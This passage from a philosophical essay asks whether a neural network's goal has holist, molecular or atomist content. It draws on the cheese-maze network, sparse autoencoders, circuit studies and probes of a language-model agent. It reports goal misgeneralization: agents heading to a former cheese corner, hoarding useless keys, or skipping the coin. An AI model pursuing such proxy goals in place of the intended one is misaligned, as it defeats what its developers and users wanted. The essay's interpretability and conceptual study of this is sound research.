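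The insulting word "Boche" is a counterexample even for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes a theory on which understanding the word means being ready to infer "x is Boche" from "x is German", and "x is cruel" from "x is Boche". Most people who understand the word would make neither inference. A transition can also be compelling for bad reasons. The mathematician John Nash said his delusions about supernatural beings came to him the same way his mathematical ideas did.

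Proper names may have no compulsory transitions. Saul Kripke argued that someone could understand the name "Aristotle" but refuse to infer "Aristotle wrote this" from "The greatest pupil of Plato wrote this". The same applies to any other description of Aristotle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that names therefore function as labels and have no meaning. This is harder to accept for goals, because a man who longs to meet a particular novelist surely has a goal with content. His case is a problem for every criterion that uses only inward relations, and it suggests that a molecularist needs an outward relation for goals about individuals.

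### The role that explains the others

Paul Horwich identifies a word's meaning with whatever basic property explains the rest of its use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people call blood, roses and stop signs "red" because they apply the word to things that look a certain way in good light. The fact that they call stop signs "red" does not explain why they apply the word to things that look that way. In general, a role is constitutive if it explains the state's other roles and they do not explain it.

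Pull is the best candidate for a constitutive role in the maze network. If the signal draws the mouse and weakens as it passes through the layers, that explains fading, but fading doesn't explain why the signal draws the mouse. Pull doesn't explain wall avoidance, but the network also needs to avoid walls on its way to the corner, so wall avoidance seems to belong to its map and not to its cheese goal in particular.

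Dead metaphors are counterexamples to Horwich's criterion. The verb "lobbying" comes from the lobbies where politicians used to meet, and the "eye" of a needle is named after the eyes of animals. The older use explains the newer one, but the newer one now has its own meaning.

The mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner of the maze is something like a dead metaphor. It goes there because the cheese used to be in that corner, so on Horwich's criterion, going to the corner could count as a derived use of the cheese goal. But when Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, the mouse still tended to head for the top right, so the corner now appears to attract it independently of the cheese.

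Georges Rey deals with this problem by combining Horwich's idea with Fodor's asymmetric dependence. A use belongs with the basic use only if it still depends on the basic use and the basic use does not depend on it. If people stopped calling animals' eyes "eyes", the eye of a needle could keep its name, but people would no longer have a reason to call a drawing of an animal's eye an "eye". By this test, the network has a separate corner goal if the corner would still attract the mouse after the cheese signal had lost its effect. Rey's criterion classifies pull, fading and wall avoidance as Horwich's does, as long as fading depends on pull and not the reverse.

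Theoretical terms are the hardest cases for Rey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as doubtful that "number", "positron" or "biological species" has a few uses on which all the others depend. Such terms seem to come in what the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker called a "package deal", and scientists may revise any part of it. If a network's goal were like this, no role would count as basic by Rey's criterion, and a holist account of the goal would be more plausible.

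Asymmetric dependence can also mislead. At one time, every way of telling that someone had polio depended on recognising symptoms such as paralysis. Asking a doctor, for example, worked only because doctors recognised the symptoms. But people later discovered that the disease is a viral infection, and paralysis was never part of what "polio" meant. The Encyclopedia uses this example against a related idea of Fodor's about how people tell what things are. Similarly, the maze network might find cheese only by its colour. Its other responses to cheese would then depend on its response to yellow, but it would not follow that its goal was to reach something yellow.

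### Testing for dependence

An experimenter can test dependence between roles more easily in a network than in a person. She can remove role A and measure role B, then restore A, remove B and measure A. If B disappears without A but A survives without B, then B depends asymmetrically on A.

The result can depend on how a researcher removes a role. If she silences the cheese signal, it no longer has an effect that could fade with distance. If she reverses the signal's effect, so that cheese repels the mouse, the repulsion may still fade with distance. So fading requires the signal to have some effect, but perhaps not a pull. To test whether the pull depends on fading, she could strengthen the signal from distant cheese until it affects the mouse as much as nearby cheese does. If the mouse still heads for the cheese, the pull does not depend on fading.

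Explanatory basicness is harder to establish, because the experimenter must also find out how one role produces another. Fading might arise because distant cheese produces a weaker signal, or because later layers respond less to a signal of the same strength. Writing signals of a fixed strength into the network would help distinguish these explanations. Mini and colleagues did something similar by setting activations in the cheese channels to a fixed value at a chosen position. This often drew the mouse to that position, but worked less well for squares further from its route to the corner. The result suggests that some of the fading arises in how later layers respond, but it is not conclusive, because the unedited network was also less likely to visit those squares.

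A removal that has no effect may be misleading. Suppose two mechanisms, a and b, can each draw the mouse to the cheese, and the strength of the pull is

pull = max(a, b).

If both mechanisms have strength 1, the pull is 1. Removing either leaves it at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the pull depended on neither. A mechanism that becomes active only after another fails is even harder to discover, because it does nothing in the intact network.

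Suppose the corner's pull on the mouse normally depends on the cheese signal, but such a backup maintains the pull when a researcher removes the signal. A researcher using Rey's test could then wrongly conclude that the network had always had a separate corner goal.

The maze network is redundant enough for this to be a real concern. For each target square, Mini and colleagues calculated an average probability of taking each correct step on the direct route there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the figure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Placing real cheese on the target worked even better, which suggests that the network also responds to cheese through mechanisms they did not find. This is evidence that several mechanisms work at the same time, but not that any of them is a backup that becomes active only when another fails.

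Researchers can reduce the risk by removing several mechanisms together. They can also feed a mechanism false information instead of disabling it, so that a backup triggered only by disabling stays inactive. Mini and colleagues did this by copying in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, but the most likely move stayed the same in 60% of the mazes. Other mechanisms may have outweighed the false signal, or the same move may have led towards both cheese positions. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence of independence until researchers rule out such explanations.

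### Enough of a cluster

Lewis's joint definition allows a state to have a content even if it fits its role imperfectly. In a weighted version of this idea, each role i has a weight wᵢ. Let rᵢ be 1 if the state has that role and 0 if it does not. The state has the content if

Σ wᵢrᵢ ≥ θ,

where θ is a threshold. If W is the sum of all the weights, role j is constitutive exactly when W − wⱼ < θ, because the state then cannot reach the threshold without it.

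Suppose pull has a weight of 3, while fading and wall avoidance each have a weight of 2. The total is 7, and the choice of threshold decides which roles are constitutive:

| Threshold | What remains without pull | What remains without fading or without wall avoidance | Constitutive roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | None |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Pull |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | All three |

For these three roles, a threshold of 5 gives the molecularist's answer and a threshold of 6 gives the strict holist's.

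At a threshold of 4, a state with fading and wall avoidance but not pull would also qualify. Such a state could make the mouse flee from cheese along open squares, most strongly when the cheese was close, and that clearly wouldn't be a goal of reaching cheese. Lowering the weight of fading to 1 would exclude it, since fading and wall avoidance would then add up to only 3. But the obvious reason for choosing that weight is that a state without pull isn't a goal of reaching cheese, which is what the criterion was supposed to explain.

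Lewis has an independent way to choose roles for everyday psychological terms. He includes the platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. One such platitude might be that someone who wants a thing tends to move towards it, which would favour pull. There is no similarly obvious platitude about how quickly the attraction should fade. Common platitudes can also be wrong, as the history of beliefs about disease and sexuality shows, and the fact that they are common does not determine the weights.

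### Roles that hold in other circumstances

The criterion of robustness comes from Wilfrid Sellars, and Robert Brandom later took it up. In *Counterfactually robust inferences, modally ruled out inferences, and semantic holism*, Salis (2015) explains it with one of Brandom's examples. If the coin in someone's pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083°C, so the inference from "copper" to this melting point helps constitute the concept. Even if every coin in the pocket happens to be copper, a silver coin put there would not be copper, so the inference from "in the pocket" to "copper" is not constitutive. People discover melting points by investigation, so constitutive inferences need not be a priori.

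For a network, a robust role would be one that persists when the maze changes. Fading does well by this standard. Mini and colleagues randomly split their mazes into training and test sets 2,000 times, and in every split, more steps to the cheese lowered the predicted chance that the mouse would pursue it. The effect had the same direction in all thirteen networks they compared, which had trained with cheese regions of different sizes. Pull is harder to assess, because the signal might raise the probability of moves towards the cheese even in mazes where the mouse goes elsewhere. The mouse never passes through a wall in any maze, but that is because the game does not allow it. By this criterion, fading therefore has at least as good a claim to be constitutive as pull does, whereas Quine's criterion makes fading incidental.

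The melting point of copper is an awkward example for this criterion, because people had the concept of copper long before anyone measured that temperature. Salis replies that someone can grasp a concept by mastering only a few of its constitutive inferences, while experts master more. Brandom also accepts that discovering a new law changes our concepts. These replies are less helpful for a network. A trained network's connections have the same weights in every maze. If the criterion applies to single connections, nearly all of them are robust, and the molecularist is close to holism again.

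Brandom also notes that every claim supports some counterfactual inferences, so robustness comes in degrees. He calls Sellars's approach viable but does not adopt it. Salis finds no direct argument for Sellars's approach and defends the weaker claim that only robust inferences are constitutive. He challenges opponents to produce a counterexample.

The weaker claim rules out one role in the maze network. During training, the cheese signal always went with moves towards the top right, because the cheese was always there. When the cheese is elsewhere, the signal can draw the mouse in another direction. The link between the signal and the top right is therefore not robust, so it is not part of what makes the signal's goal a goal of reaching cheese. But Salis's claim doesn't settle whether fading is constitutive, because fading passes the robustness test.

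### Agreement, disagreement and differences of kind

The verdicts on the three roles, and the kind of difference that each criterion provides, are as follows:

| Criterion | Pull | Fading | Wall avoidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviousness (Quine) | Constitutive | Incidental | Incidental | Degree |
| Reference (Devitt) | Depends on the theory of reference | Probably incidental | Probably incidental | Kind |
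| Compelling transitions (Peacocke) | Constitutive if direct | Constitutive if direct | Unclear | Kind |
| Explanation (Horwich) | Probably constitutive | Incidental if pull helps explain it | Incidental | Kind, if one role explains the rest |
| Asymmetric dependence (Rey) | Probably constitutive | Incidental if it depends on pull | Incidental | Kind, if dependence is complete |
| Weighted cluster (Lewis) | Depends on weights and threshold | Depends on weights and threshold | Depends on weights and threshold | Degree |
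| Robustness (Sellars and Brandom) | Probably constitutive | Constitutive | Unclear | Degree |

Most of the criteria count pull as constitutive, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rey's proposal develops Horwich's and anyone who already thinks that the network wants cheese is likely to apply a criterion in a way that makes pull important. The disagreement over fading matters more. On Quine's criterion, the distance to the cheese affects the pursuit of the goal but isn't part of the goal, while on the robustness criterion "if near" may be part of the goal's content.

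Yen demands a difference in kind between constitutive roles and other roles. Obviousness, weight and robustness vary by degrees, and setting a threshold for any of them would draw a sharp line without explaining why it belongs there. Devitt's criterion offers a difference in kind, because a relation either helps to fix reference or does not. Peacocke's does too, but it treats nearly every transition in the maze network alike.

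Horwich's and Rey's criteria give a difference in kind only when explanation or dependence runs entirely one way. Experiments on a network may show dependence in both directions. Suppose that removing role A weakens role B by 70%, while removing B weakens A by 5%. B depends more on A than A does on B, but this is a difference of degree. A molecularist could insist on complete dependence, but in a network as redundant as this one she might then find no basic role.

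Rey's criterion still seems the most promising for the maze network. It can separate the cheese goal from the corner goal, and researchers can test it without first deciding what either goal is about. But it does not by itself identify a goal's content, because a signal that marked the corner could draw the mouse in the same way. So a molecularist who follows Rey needs inward relations to determine which roles belong to a goal and an outward relation to determine what the goal is about. She must also assume that there is only one way to divide the network's causal structure into roles such as pull and fading.

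## Whether a network has one set of roles to choose from

Holists and molecularists start from a list of the network's states and the relations between them. An atomist needs only a state that bears the right relation to cheese. A network plainly has units and weights, but these may not determine which larger states it contains. Some philosophers have argued that a network may have no separate states of the right kind, and recent experiments suggest that it may have too many candidates.

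### Many propositions in the same weights

Alice wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. Either desire could lead her to go to the office, and everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) use this example in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* to show that people treat beliefs and desires as separate states. A person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can be active while another is idle. Ramsey and his co-authors call this assumption propositional modularity and argue that some neural networks violate it.

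Their Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify sixteen sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), each coded as a string of sixteen zeros and ones. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classed "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, neither of which was in its training set.

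Each weight in Network A helps store information about many propositions, and each proposition depends on weights throughout the network. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have fur" helped produce a particular answer. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no separate part of Network B stood for the new proposition, whereas a database would have gained a single entry. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences from different starting weights would probably also differ throughout.

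Ramsey and colleagues think the argument extends to desires, so it should extend to goals. If the maze network used the same weights to approach cheese, approach the corner and avoid walls, no part of it would have the role of the cheese goal. The eleven cheese channels suggest that the maze network keeps its functions more separate than Network A does, although cheese also affects the mouse by routes outside those channels.

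They conclude only that if human memory works like Network A, people have no beliefs as everyday psychology conceives them. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* replies that a theory can fail to vindicate everyday psychology without refuting it, just as quantum physics does not vindicate our belief in tables and chairs but does not imply that there are none. This reply may save beliefs and goals, but it doesn't give the molecularist a list of inner states.

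Some critics suggest looking for the list in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep beliefs for years, while the pattern exists only as long as the sentence is in the input. Their answer is weaker for goals, because some goals need to last only as long as the action they guide. They also concede that discovering a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument.

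### The search for a hidden list

Researchers now have a method of looking for such a code in a network's activations. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many units that each correspond to one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to redescribe the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector x into a list of numbers f, usually a longer one, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

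f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ sets most entries of f to zero. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λS(f),

where S(f) is a penalty that grows as more entries are active and λ sets its importance. Each entry of f is called a latent. The researcher chooses the number of latents, or dictionary size, before training.

If the latents were the network's real parts, they could serve as the list of states. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They compared eight sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. They also compared two trained on another model.

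One test for completeness is to add latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilds the activations more accurately, it was missing something. Many latents improved the reconstruction in this way. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents divide further by training another sparse autoencoder on the direction in which each latent pushes the rebuilt activations. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, picked the right latent out of five in 73% of 1,000 cases when given descriptions of the latent's parts. But the breakdown was incomplete, because the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions.

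An invented example in the same paper shows why larger dictionaries may contain compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only "blue square" has to be active. The penalty on active latents therefore favours the nine compounds, although they add no information.

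Leask and colleagues do not discuss goals, but the same thing could happen with "cheese if near". One dictionary might have separate latents for "cheese" and "near", and another might have a single latent for "nearby cheese". With the first dictionary, distance influences the cheese state through an inward relation, and the molecularist has to decide whether that relation is constitutive. With the second, distance is part of what the state responds to, so the molecularist has no such relation to classify. The choice of dictionary also affects an atomist like Fodor, who might say that one state means cheese and the other means nearby cheese.

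The experiments show that this method doesn't yield canonical units in the models tested, and Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist. They advise researchers to choose whatever dictionary size suits the task. This advice is sensible for engineering, but a molecularist who followed it would let her own purposes help decide what the network's goal is.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

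A list of features does not include their roles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers study circuits to describe how components interact to produce a behaviour. It adds that circuits are only one way to model what happens inside a network. In the 1990s, for example, some researchers studied networks that read a sentence word by word and described them as machines that move between a small number of states.

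A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that contains a path from input to output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one circuit explains a network's behaviour. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

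There are several ways to compute this. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answers "true" if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, and answers "true" in either case. The two algorithms always give the same answers, but only the first has an intermediate state for whether both inputs are 1.

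Méloux and colleagues removed everything outside each circuit and kept the 85 circuits that still gave every correct answer. They then tried to interpret each unit as a simple logical operation and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that might carry the algorithms' intermediate states. To test a match, they overwrote a group's activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

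As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding more than four operations did not reduce it further. This gives some hope that a network trained on many tasks has fewer possible explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

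Some of this variety may come from how the researchers tested circuits. Removing the rest of the network shows what a circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact network. But two algorithms still passed the overwriting test, which leaves the rest of the network in place. A difference in level of detail can't explain the result either, because Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the standard of explanation fixed.

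The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier findings that a circuit can change markedly when researchers rephrase the prompts used to find it. The model might contain several circuits for the behaviour, or the search method might be unreliable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. But Lewis's method of joint definition needs a unique or nearly unique one, because it does not pick out a goal if several series of states fit the theory equally well.

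### A thousand networks and two tasks

The same goal may also look different from one network to the next. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating points from two clusters, with different clusters in each task. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Given enough networks for a reliable result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

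Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that in most cases so many different weights can realise a goal that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart. They admit that the type of classifier may explain this result, but think this less likely because both types failed.

A simpler case shows how a classifier could fail even though the weights contain the answer. Suppose a network passes a number through two connections in a row, multiplying it by each weight. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, as do −2 and −3. Weights of 2 and −3 multiply it by −6, as do −2 and 3. No linear classifier can separate the first two networks from the other two by their raw weights, but the product of each network's weights separates them. Similarly, someone who ran the 1,000 networks on sample points could probably tell which task most of them had learned. The experiment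 is therefore better evidence that raw weights are a poor place to look for a goal than that there is no goal to find. Sorting points into clusters is also a very minimal example of having a goal.

A functionalist would have expected the result, since different physical states can play the same role. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock have few parts in common, but both keep time. Ramsey and colleagues claim that networks storing "Dogs have fur" share no feature that a theory of units and weights could describe, but a functionalist can similarly reply that the networks might share a role.

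However, the reply assumes that each network has a state that plays the role. Ramsey and colleagues deny this for networks like theirs, and the experiments with "exclusive or" raise the opposite problem, that one network can contain several candidates. Functionalism allows one role to have many realisers, but it does not explain what to say when a single network fits many sets of roles.

A correct list might contain no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task. In their view, the mice could reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

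### A map and a plan in one language model

Researchers have had more success with activations than Rajcic and Søgaard had with raw weights. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls.

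The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a key was needed to open a door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training texts to associate keys with progress in games.

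They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations. A non-linear probe, given activations from before the model began to reason, correctly classified about 70% of the grid squares as wall, open space, agent or goal. On one grid size, the non-linear probe reached 76% and a linear probe only 39%. The non-linear probe usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, with an average error of less than two steps.

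On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the map that the probe had decoded. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right according to the decoded map, which suggests that the model may have been pursuing the goal with a faulty map. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches would occur by chance, and the real grid fitted the moves better overall, at about 87%. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map did worse because it reduced a blurred position to a single square. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but it also gave each move more ways to count as optimal.

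Another probe was used to look for plans by predicting moves from the model's activations. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% from those recorded before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, though accuracy was only 7% at five moves. The map was also harder to decode after reasoning. So the states a researcher can find depend on when she records the activations, even for one model doing one task.

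These results are evidence that something inside a network can correspond to a map or a plan, but they are weaker evidence about goals. The model was always instructed to reach the goal square, and only the square's position varied, so the probe could learn where the model represented the square but not what made the model try to reach it. In the terms of Lewis's method, the probe found a candidate for the map m, but not for the goal g.

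Finding information in the activations also does not show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues copied activations between runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they copied every layer at once, and only at the grid text or just before the answer. Copying a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. They leave open what causal role the decoded map plays, and a role-based theory of content needs an answer to that question.

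### Counting by connection or by feature

A small invented network shows how the choice of units can affect the dispute between holists and molecularists. Let c measure how strongly cheese appears in one direction, and w how strongly a wall does. Two hidden units mix the two:

h₁ = c + w,

h₂ = c − w.

The network approaches cheese with strength h₁ + h₂ = 2c and avoids walls with strength h₁ − h₂ = 2w. Four connections lead from the hidden units to these two outputs. The effects of removing each connection are:

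| Connection removed | Approach | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2c | 2w |
| h₁ to approach | c − w | 2w |
| h₂ to approach | c + w | 2w |
| h₁ to avoidance | 2c | w − c |
| h₂ to avoidance | 2c | w + c |

Removing any connection either halves the pull of cheese or makes cheese affect wall avoidance. So if we count each connection as a separate role, we can't remove one without changing the rest of cheese's role, which looks like holism.

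We can instead count roles by features. The average of h₁ and h₂ is c, which affects only approach, and half their difference is w, which affects only avoidance. Halving both connections to avoidance weakens the response to walls and leaves the response to cheese unchanged. A molecularist can therefore call the pull towards cheese constitutive and the avoidance of walls incidental. Both ways of counting describe the same network, and each description follows from the other by simple arithmetic.

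Graded holism also depends on how one counts roles. In the earlier calculation, deleting the one strong role and keeping the nine weak ones gave a similarity of 0.71. If three channels of strength 1 each make up the strong role and are counted separately, deleting all three gives a similarity of √(9/12), or 0.87, so the same edit now seems to change the goal less.

Whether cheese and walls have separate effects is a fact about the network, and describing the network by features makes that fact easier to see. If the approach output were 2h₁ instead of h₁ + h₂, its strength would be 2c + 2w. Both walls and cheese would then affect it, and no redescription of the hidden units could remove the influence of walls.

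There is also a reason to prefer features to single connections here. Inferential roles link states that have content, and neither h₁ nor h₂ has an obvious content of its own, since each responds to a mixture of cheese and wall. Single connections may therefore not be the relations that the holist and the molecularist disagree about. But this reason requires us to know which states have content before we count their roles. If we pick out c because it varies with cheese, we use an outward relation, as the molecularist already had to do to say what a goal is about.

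The argument does not help when both descriptions use contentful features, such as "cheese" and "near" in one and "nearby cheese" in the other. The molecularist could then ask which conclusions hold under every description that predicts the effects of edits equally well. Both of these descriptions include a state that draws the mouse to cheese, so pull is important whichever one we choose, but the status of fading depends on the choice. Unless we have an independent reason to prefer one description, calling the goal "cheese if near" reflects our choice of features as much as a discovery about the network.

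Experiments could supply such a reason. If a signal for distance also affected other behaviour, and a researcher could change it without changing the response to cheese, counting two states would make sense. If the two could never be separated, a single state for nearby cheese would be the better description. Some of the maze network's channels might also combine cheese and distance while others keep them apart. In that case there may be no fact about whether "if near" belongs to the goal's content, even if everyone agrees that the mouse is after cheese.

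## What each answer predicts when a network is edited

Holists, molecularists and atomists would disagree about which edits change a network's goal, even if they agreed on a list of the network's states. An edit is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights. A change to the activations lasts only while someone keeps applying it, but a change to the weights, such as one made by further training, persists. The philosophers behind the three answers did not discuss editing networks, so the predictions here extend their views.

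### Four possible outcomes

Suppose someone edits the maze network and the mouse stops going to the cheese. The edit could have had any of these outcomes:

- changed content: the network still has a goal, but of something else, such as reaching the nearest dead end;
- lost goalhood: the state that made the mouse pursue cheese no longer makes it pursue anything;
- changed belief or skill: the network still has the goal of reaching cheese, but its map is wrong or it can no longer find its way;
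- changed behaviour only: the goal, map and skills are intact, but something interferes with the movements, such as a fault that turns every step to the left into a pause.

An edit can have more than one of these outcomes, or none. Langosco and colleagues distinguish only two kinds of failure. In their platform game, an agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in capability, while one that misses the coin and runs to the end of the level has the wrong goal. This roughly separates a loss of skill from a change of content. But a mouse that no longer pursued anything might wander just like one that had forgotten how to get through mazes, so a loss of goalhood could easily look like a failure of capability.

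A strict holist can hardly use the last two categories on their own, because weakening a skill or breaking the link to an output changes one of the goal's relations within the network, and so also changes the goal's content. They can accept a pure change of behaviour only if its cause lies outside the network, as when a programmer swaps the game's left and right controls.

### Five edits, five predictions

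The table applies each answer to five edits of the maze network. It assumes that the network has a goal of reaching cheese, carried by the cheese signal and the connections through which that signal moves the mouse. The molecularist in the table counts pull as constitutive and treats fading and wall avoidance as incidental. Atomism has two columns because a covariation atomist like Fodor looks at what activates a state now, while a training-history atomist like Millikan looks at which of the state's past effects explain why it is there.

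| Edit | Strict holism | Graded holism | Molecularism | Covariation atomism | Training-history atomism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false cheese signal, applied at every step | New content if the edit counts as part of the network; otherwise a false belief | Almost the same content, since few relations change | False belief, since the signal still pulls | False belief, since cheese can still activate the signal | False belief, since the signal has the same history |
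| Weaker wall avoidance | New content, since a relation has changed | Slightly different content | Less skill, since the role was incidental | Less skill, since cheese still activates the signal | Less skill, since the signal has the same history |
| Removal of the cheese-tracking channels | Goal lost or replaced, since many relations are gone | Very different content, unless other states have similar relations | Lost goalhood, unless other states supply the pull | Representation lost, unless other states respond to cheese | Representation lost, unless training gave other states the same function |
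| Small noise in all weights, with no change on any test | New content, since nearly every relation has changed | Almost identical content | No change, since the pull remains | No change, if cheese still activates the signal in the same way | No change, since noise is not training |
| Retraining with cheese placed at random | New content after every update that alters a relation | Content changes gradually | Same content if the pull remains and "if near" was never part of the goal | Changed from "cheese or corner" to "cheese" if the corner loses its effect | Changed to "cheese", since rewards now depend on cheese in any position |

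A strict holist has to say where the network ends before saying whether the false signal changes its goal. The edit overwrites an activation that would normally depend on earlier layers. If the program that does this is part of the network, the signal has lost an inward relation. If the program is an outside influence, like a picture held up in front of the mouse, all the network's own relations are unchanged. The covariation atomist's prediction is also conditional, since Fodor needs a reason to exclude activations that a researcher writes in by hand.

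The noise edit shows how differently the two kinds of holist treat small changes. List the strengths of all the goal's inward relations as a vector, and add random noise whose length is a fraction ε of the vector's own length. When there are many relations, the noise is almost at right angles to the original vector, so the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is about

1 / √(1 + ε²).

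Noise of 1% gives a similarity of 0.99995, and noise of 10% gives 0.995. A graded holist can call these the same goal for any practical purpose, while a strict holist has to call them new goals, even though nobody could find the difference by testing. Strict holism is consistent with this, since it doesn't imply that changes of content are detectable. But developers often round a network's weights to save memory, and if every rounding replaces the goal, strict holism cannot help them find out whether rounding has done any harm.

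Independent noise builds up slowly. After n rounds its total length is about √n times that of one round, so 10,000 rounds of 1% noise bring ε to 1 and the similarity down to 0.71, the same as losing the strong role in the earlier example. A graded holist would have to say the goal had changed substantially, even if the mouse had passed every test along the way. A molecularist would disagree as long as the pull remained.

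The outcome of removing the channels depends on the method. If a researcher deletes them, no state remains to have content. If she only cuts the connections from them to the mouse's movements, a covariation atomist will say that they still represent cheese but are no longer part of a goal. A training-history atomist can go further and say that even silenced channels are still for finding cheese, just as a blind eye is still an organ for seeing.

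The two atomists disagree most clearly about retraining. A network might already go to the cheese in every maze, even though the cheese was always in the corner during training. Retraining it with the cheese placed at random might leave every weight unchanged. The covariation atomist would then see no change in the goal, but the training-history atomist could say that the goal had become more definite, because the new rewards help explain why the network still has those weights. Adding noise, by contrast, changes every weight without adding to the history of selection.

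The available evidence on random placement comes from separate agents trained from scratch. In the platform game, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some training levels and at the end of the level in the rest. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin. These results show which goals training tends to produce, but not what happens to a goal that a network already has. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a similar mixture for mazes, placing the cheese at random with probability α and in one corner otherwise. A developer could retrain a single network while raising α from 0 to 1 in tiny steps. The training-history atomist would then have to say when the goal's content changed from "cheese in the corner" to "cheese", or accept that it was indefinite for a while.

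### From content to behaviour

A theory of content needs an assumption beyond the entries in the table to predict where the mouse will go next. One such assumption is that a network with the goal of reaching X will go to X whenever its information about X is correct and it has the skill to get there. The assumption has to hold in mazes that nobody has tried, since otherwise it only summarises past tests.

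Strict holism is the least able to predict the mouse's behavior on its own. It implies only that the content is new, not what the new content is, and the mouse might behave exactly as before. A holist who knew every inward relation could work out the mouse's movements from them, but this would amount to running the network, and the prediction would not use the content.

The atomist has the opposite difficulty, because the same content is compatible with very different behaviour. For example, if a mouse always walks to the corner and we say its goal is cheese, that goal alone would suggest that it will go wherever the cheese is. We can predict its next walk to the corner only by adding that it falsely believes the cheese is there.

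The molecularist comes closest, because a role like pull is defined partly by behaviour. If the goal survives an edit, the signal must still raise the probability of moves towards the cheese. But the corner may attract the mouse more strongly in a particular maze, and the signal may lose its pull in mazes unlike those in the tests. The noise edit raises the same problem. A mouse that chose between two paths with probabilities of 51% and 49% might reverse its preference after a tiny change to the weights, and the tests might not include a maze where the choice was that close.

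An experiment without editing shows how much a prediction depends on the assumption about how an agent pursues its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An observer who thought its goal was to open chests, and assumed it would gather only the keys it needed, would have predicted its behavior wrongly. She could then decide that the goal was really to collect keys, or she could keep her view of the goal and drop the assumption about how the agent pursued it. The same choice arises whenever an edited network does something unexpected.

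### Edits to the maze network

In an early case of editing a trained network's apparent goals, Mini and colleagues (2023) changed the network's activations while it ran and left its weights unchanged. They made all the edits in one layer, which has 32,768 activations and contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels.

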